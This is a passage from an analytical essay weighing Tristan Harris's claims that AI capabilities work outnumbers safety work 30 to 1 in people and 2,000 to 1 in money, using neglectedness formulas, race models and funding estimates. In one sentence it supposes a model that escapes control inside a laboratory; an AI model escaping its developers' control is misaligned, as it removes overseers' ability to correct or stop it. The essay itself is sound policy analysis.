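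### The value of an extra worker

80,000 Hours, whose estimate of 300 people appeared on the slide, compares problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Multiplying the three gives the good that one extra worker would do:

> good done per extra worker = importance × tractability × neglectedness

Each factor is a fraction:

- importance is the good done for each percent of the problem solved;
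- tractability is the percentage of the problem solved for each percent increase in the number of workers;
- neglectedness is the percentage increase in the number of workers that one extra person brings about.

The middle terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra worker. Neglectedness therefore depends on how many people already work on safety, not on how many work on capabilities. One recruit enlarges a field of 300 by 0.33% and a field of 1,100 by 0.09%.

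A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of people in a field solves the same additional share of the problem. Going from 300 to 600 people then achieves as much as going from 600 to 1,200. If N people solve a share k × ln(N), where k is a constant, one more person adds about k/N.

Suppose safety research grows from 300 people to 1,100, about the number McAleese counted in 2025, while capabilities research grows from 9,000 to 33,000. The ratio is 30 to 1 at both dates, but an extra safety worker adds k/300 at the first date and k/1,100 at the second, about 3.7 times less. If safety had instead stayed at 300 while capabilities tripled to 27,000, the ratio would have risen to 90 to 1 and neglectedness would not have changed.

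Capabilities research can still affect the result through the other two factors. More builders might make a catastrophe more likely, which would make safety work more important, or they might produce models that safety researchers can learn from, which would make that work more tractable. Either effect needs evidence other than a ratio of headcounts.

### If safety has to be finished first

The ratio matters more if safety researchers have to solve certain problems before AI systems reach some dangerous level of capability. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter calling for more safety funding, likewise argues that if alignment and capabilities are in a race, their relative funding matters, and doubling alignment funding should have a similar effect to halving capabilities funding.

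Suppose the remaining safety problems would take one person 3,000 years to solve, and the remaining steps to a dangerous system would take one person 90,000 years. With 300 people on safety and 9,000 on capabilities, both groups finish in ten years. If the dangerous system needs only 60,000 years of work, it arrives in under seven years, before the safety problems are solved. If it needs 120,000, the safety work is finished more than three years before the system arrives.

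With 30 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, safety work finishes first only if capabilities researchers have more than 30 times as much work left to do. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either amount of work, so it is hard to say whether the ratio is too high for safety to finish first.

In this example, multiplying both groups by 3.7 leaves the race tied but shortens it to under three years. The ratio therefore bears on whether safety is on course to finish in time. Even in a race, though, how much one more person would help depends on the number of safety researchers. A recruit lowers the ratio by about 0.33% when there are 300 and by 0.09% when there are 1,100.

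Doubling the safety researchers and halving the capabilities researchers also leave different margins, though the letter treats them as equivalent. Starting from the tie at ten years, doubling the safety researchers lets them finish in five years, five years before the dangerous system. Halving the capabilities researchers delays the system to year twenty, ten years after the safety work is done. Safety work finishes first in both cases, but slowing capabilities gives people more time to notice mistakes.

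This all assumes something like a finish line, and that safety researchers can do their work before anyone reaches it. If some safety problems only become clear once researchers can study a very capable model, extra people today may not help much with those. The example also assumes that twice as many people work twice as fast, that the two kinds of work are separate, and that progress is limited by people rather than computing power. The last assumption seems especially doubtful for capabilities research.

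### How Harris has used the comparison

In the 2023 talk, Harris used the ratio to reject the reassurance that plenty of people were working on safety, not to advise anyone on where an extra worker would do the most good. The talk's later call for slower public release of AI models fits the race argument better than the formula.

The ratio only partly supports Harris and Raskin's proposal, because they asked companies to slow public releases but not research. If the danger comes from a model that escapes control inside a laboratory, delaying its release may not give safety workers any more time. But most of the talk's examples, such as voice-cloning scams, were harms that begin when the public gets the technology. For those, a slower release gives safety workers longer to prepare.

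Harris used the ratio again in a talk at the AI for Good Global Summit, a United Nations conference. According to Omoro's *Tristan Harris at the AI for Good Global Summit*, he described a 30-to-1 gap between people publishing papers on capabilities and people publishing papers on safety. This wording is closer to the slide, which counted conference authors, and so slightly strengthens the case that the slide was the original source. Omoro presents the gap as evidence that safety urgently needs more resources, which is different from arguing for a slowdown.

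Harris's account of early 2023 suggests that a shortage of people was not the main problem. He had assumed that a thousand people were already working on safety and governance, but in the 2026 interview with the podcaster Sam Harris (transcribed by The Singju Post), he said the problem was that their policy papers weren't turning into action. If he is right, another thousand people writing similar papers would have greatly improved the ratio but might not have achieved much.

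In the same interview, Harris recalled going to an effective altruism conference in about 2015 and being annoyed that the people there were "obsessed" with AI while ignoring social media. He later changed his mind and decided he had been wrong, because AI had become much more capable, which in the formula is a change in importance. By the same formula, AI safety had become less neglected in the meantime, because the field had grown.

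### The 2,000-to-1 spending gap

By 2026 Harris was comparing money instead of people. In March, on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he said that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, "did an analysis" and found a gap of about 2,000 to 1 between money for making AI more powerful and money for making it "safe or understandable". In an April interview with Chris Williamson, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Harris again credited Russell but described the smaller amount as money for making AI "controllable, aligned, or safe".

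An analysis by Russell that gives this ratio is hard to find. The show notes for The Great Simplification's *Ending the AI Arms Race* list Russell's textbook at this point in the conversation, followed by a link about the funding gap that doesn't name him. In his July 2023 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell said that eight organisations had raised $20 billion to develop AGI in the first three months of that year. He took the figure from Ian Hogarth, a co-author of the State of AI Report, and put it at about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds research across the sciences. He said that foundations and private individuals paid for most AI safety research, but he gave no total.

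Another ratio attributed to Russell, 10,000 to 1, is easier to reconstruct. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, a reference page last updated in December 2025, credits him with it and also says that companies spend more than $100 billion building AGI while the public sector spends about $10 million on safety research. Dividing $100 billion by $10 million gives 10,000. Because this calculation counts only public spending on safety, it leaves out the foundations that Russell had named as the main funders and the companies' own safety teams.

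If one side of the comparison is $100 billion, a ratio of 2,000 to 1 requires the other to be $50 million. Russell may have used an estimate of that size, or he may have compared different things altogether. Until someone finds his calculation, the 2,000-to-1 ratio has the same weakness the 30-to-1 ratio had in 2023.

Right after citing the Russell figure, Harris told The Great Simplification that, according to another study, the main AI safety organisations had spent about $155 million, and that he believed companies spent as much in a single day. If the $155 million covers a year, the ratio of company spending to safety spending is 365 to 1, less than a fifth of the figure he had just given. The table compares several ways of calculating the ratio.

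| Spending on AI | Spending on safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion a year by companies | $10 million, public sector only | 10,000 to 1 |
| $100 billion a year by companies | $160 million, EA Crux Project's figure for government programmes | 625 to 1 |
| $100 billion a year by companies | $250–400 million, EA Crux Project's estimate for the world | 250–400 to 1 |
| $155 million a day, Harris's belief | $155 million a year at the main safety organisations | 365 to 1 |
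| $600 billion, expected US capital spending on AI in 2026 | $155 million a year at the main safety organisations | about 3,900 to 1 |

The $600 billion in the last row comes from Fortune (2026), which reported in February that US capital spending on AI would exceed that amount. That figure suggests Harris's guess about daily spending was, if anything, low. But the ratio is pushed up by counting data centres that run existing products for paying customers, and by a $155 million safety figure that probably leaves out safety work inside the AI companies.

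Harris compared the 2,000-to-1 gap to making a car 2,000 times faster without steering it. The analogy is a reason to have a steering wheel, but it doesn't show how much to spend on one. Car makers presumably spend more on engines than on steering, but that doesn't mean their cars can't turn.

### Objections to using a ratio

Some work counts as both building AI and making it safer. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's possible answers, a system learns from the rankings to recognize good answers, and the model is trained further to give them. Russell said this method improves ChatGPT's usability and quality, and also makes the chatbot less likely to give dangerous medical advice or help with bioweapons. If 450 of the 9,000 builders do this kind of work, counting them as safety researchers instead lowers the ratio from 30 to 1 to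 about 11 to 1.

The best reply is that such methods don't solve the problem that worries people most. Russell listed learning from human feedback among the approaches to safe design, but he also called current versions "highly porous" and compared them to a nuclear plant that constantly leaks and often explodes. Someone who shares that view could accept the ratio of 11 to 1 and still think far too few people work on keeping control of much more capable systems. They would then need a count of those people specifically.

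More fundamentally, nobody has shown what the right ratio would be. In mature engineering, safety is part of the job. A contributor to the online discussion *Couldn’t the money spent on AI safety research be better spend* quoted Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", only about building bridges. Very few people might therefore be counted as bridge-safety researchers even if every bridge were sound.

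Russell argued, though, that AI had not yet become like bridge-building, because the field's research agenda had not included making systems do what people want. In his testimony, he said that makers of aircraft, nuclear plants and medicines must show that their products meet safety criteria before selling them. For AI, he said, nobody yet knew how to write a criterion that would rule out only the systems that pose an existential risk.

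This reply supports the worry about safety but not the use of the ratio to measure it. If safety should be part of every builder's job, the remedy is to change what builders do, which would not necessarily add any separate safety researchers. It might even make the ratio meaningless, since there would no longer be two groups to count.

Headcounts also ignore skill, computing power and access to models. Russell wanted the law to give researchers access to AI systems that interact with large numbers of people, which could make their work much more productive without changing the ratio. The usual reply is that safety researchers probably have less of all three, so headcounts understate the imbalance. That seems likely for computing power, but there is very little evidence about skill. EA Crux Project puts the median experience of safety researchers at two to five years but rates the quality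 of its data on this as "very low".

Comparing spending accounts for some of these differences, which is a good reason for Harris to have switched to it. But training a large model takes enormous computing power, while some theoretical safety research needs little more than a salary, so a spending ratio can be very high even when both sides have what they need.

Finally, counts of the safety field tend to leave out academics, as Gavin Leech objected in a 2020 essay. This affects the case for neglectedness as well as the ratio. If academics contributed as much useful work as another 300 full-time safety researchers, the field would be twice as large, and with logarithmic returns an extra person would add half as much. Much academic work is arguably only loosely related to catastrophic risk and should count for less, but it could still count for something, and how much is largely a matter of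 judgement.

### Whether safety is still neglected

Estimates of safety spending show how much the two meanings of "neglected" can differ. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that the world spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017. The 2017 contribution to the discussion of bridges said that AI research received about 100 times as much funding as safety, and argued that it would be weird to spend only 1% of a project's effort on making sure it did what it should.

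If Harris's later figures are roughly right, the ratio rose twentyfold by 2026, from 100:1 to 2,000:1. Over about the same period, safety spending rose seventeenfold, from $9 million to $155 million. Safety therefore became much more neglected as measured by the ratio, but much less neglected under the formula, because with logarithmic returns an extra dollar would achieve only a seventeenth as much. The estimates don't all cover the same organisations, so neither change is exact, but the two measures clearly give opposite results.

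EA Crux Project still considered safety research "severely under-resourced" at the end of 2025. It put the ratio at 50 to 100 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, and said that capabilities research was growing by 30–40% a year, against about 25% for safety. But it also acknowledged that no comprehensive count of capabilities researchers exists, and estimated that there were 30,000 to 100,000. With 1,100 safety researchers, the ratio would be between 27 to 1 and 91 to 1, and the low end of that range is slightly below Harris's 30 to 1. The difference in growth rates is no more certain, because it also depends on the number of capabilities researchers.

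The same page describes a disagreement about whether the safety field is large enough. Optimists think it is growing fast enough if people focus on the most useful research, while pessimists think it needs ten times as many researchers because powerful AI may arrive soon. Ten times 1,100 is 11,000, which is more than the number of authors at NeurIPS in 2022. The disagreement is mostly about how hard the problems are and how much time remains, so a more accurate ratio would probably not settle it.

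80,000 Hours also continued to call the problem neglected in 2025, even though it thought a few thousand people might be working on major AI risks. An extra worker would add a tenth as much to a field of 3,000 people as to a field of 300. That could still be more than the person would add elsewhere, if the stakes are as high as 80,000 Hours believes.

Judging that requires comparing safety with other problems rather than with capabilities research. EA Crux Project estimates that philanthropists give $9–15 billion a year to work on climate change, at least 20 times its estimate of all spending on AI safety. Governments and companies also spend heavily on the climate, so the full difference must be larger. This is better evidence than any count of AI builders that safety is neglected in the sense that matters for choosing a career or a donation.
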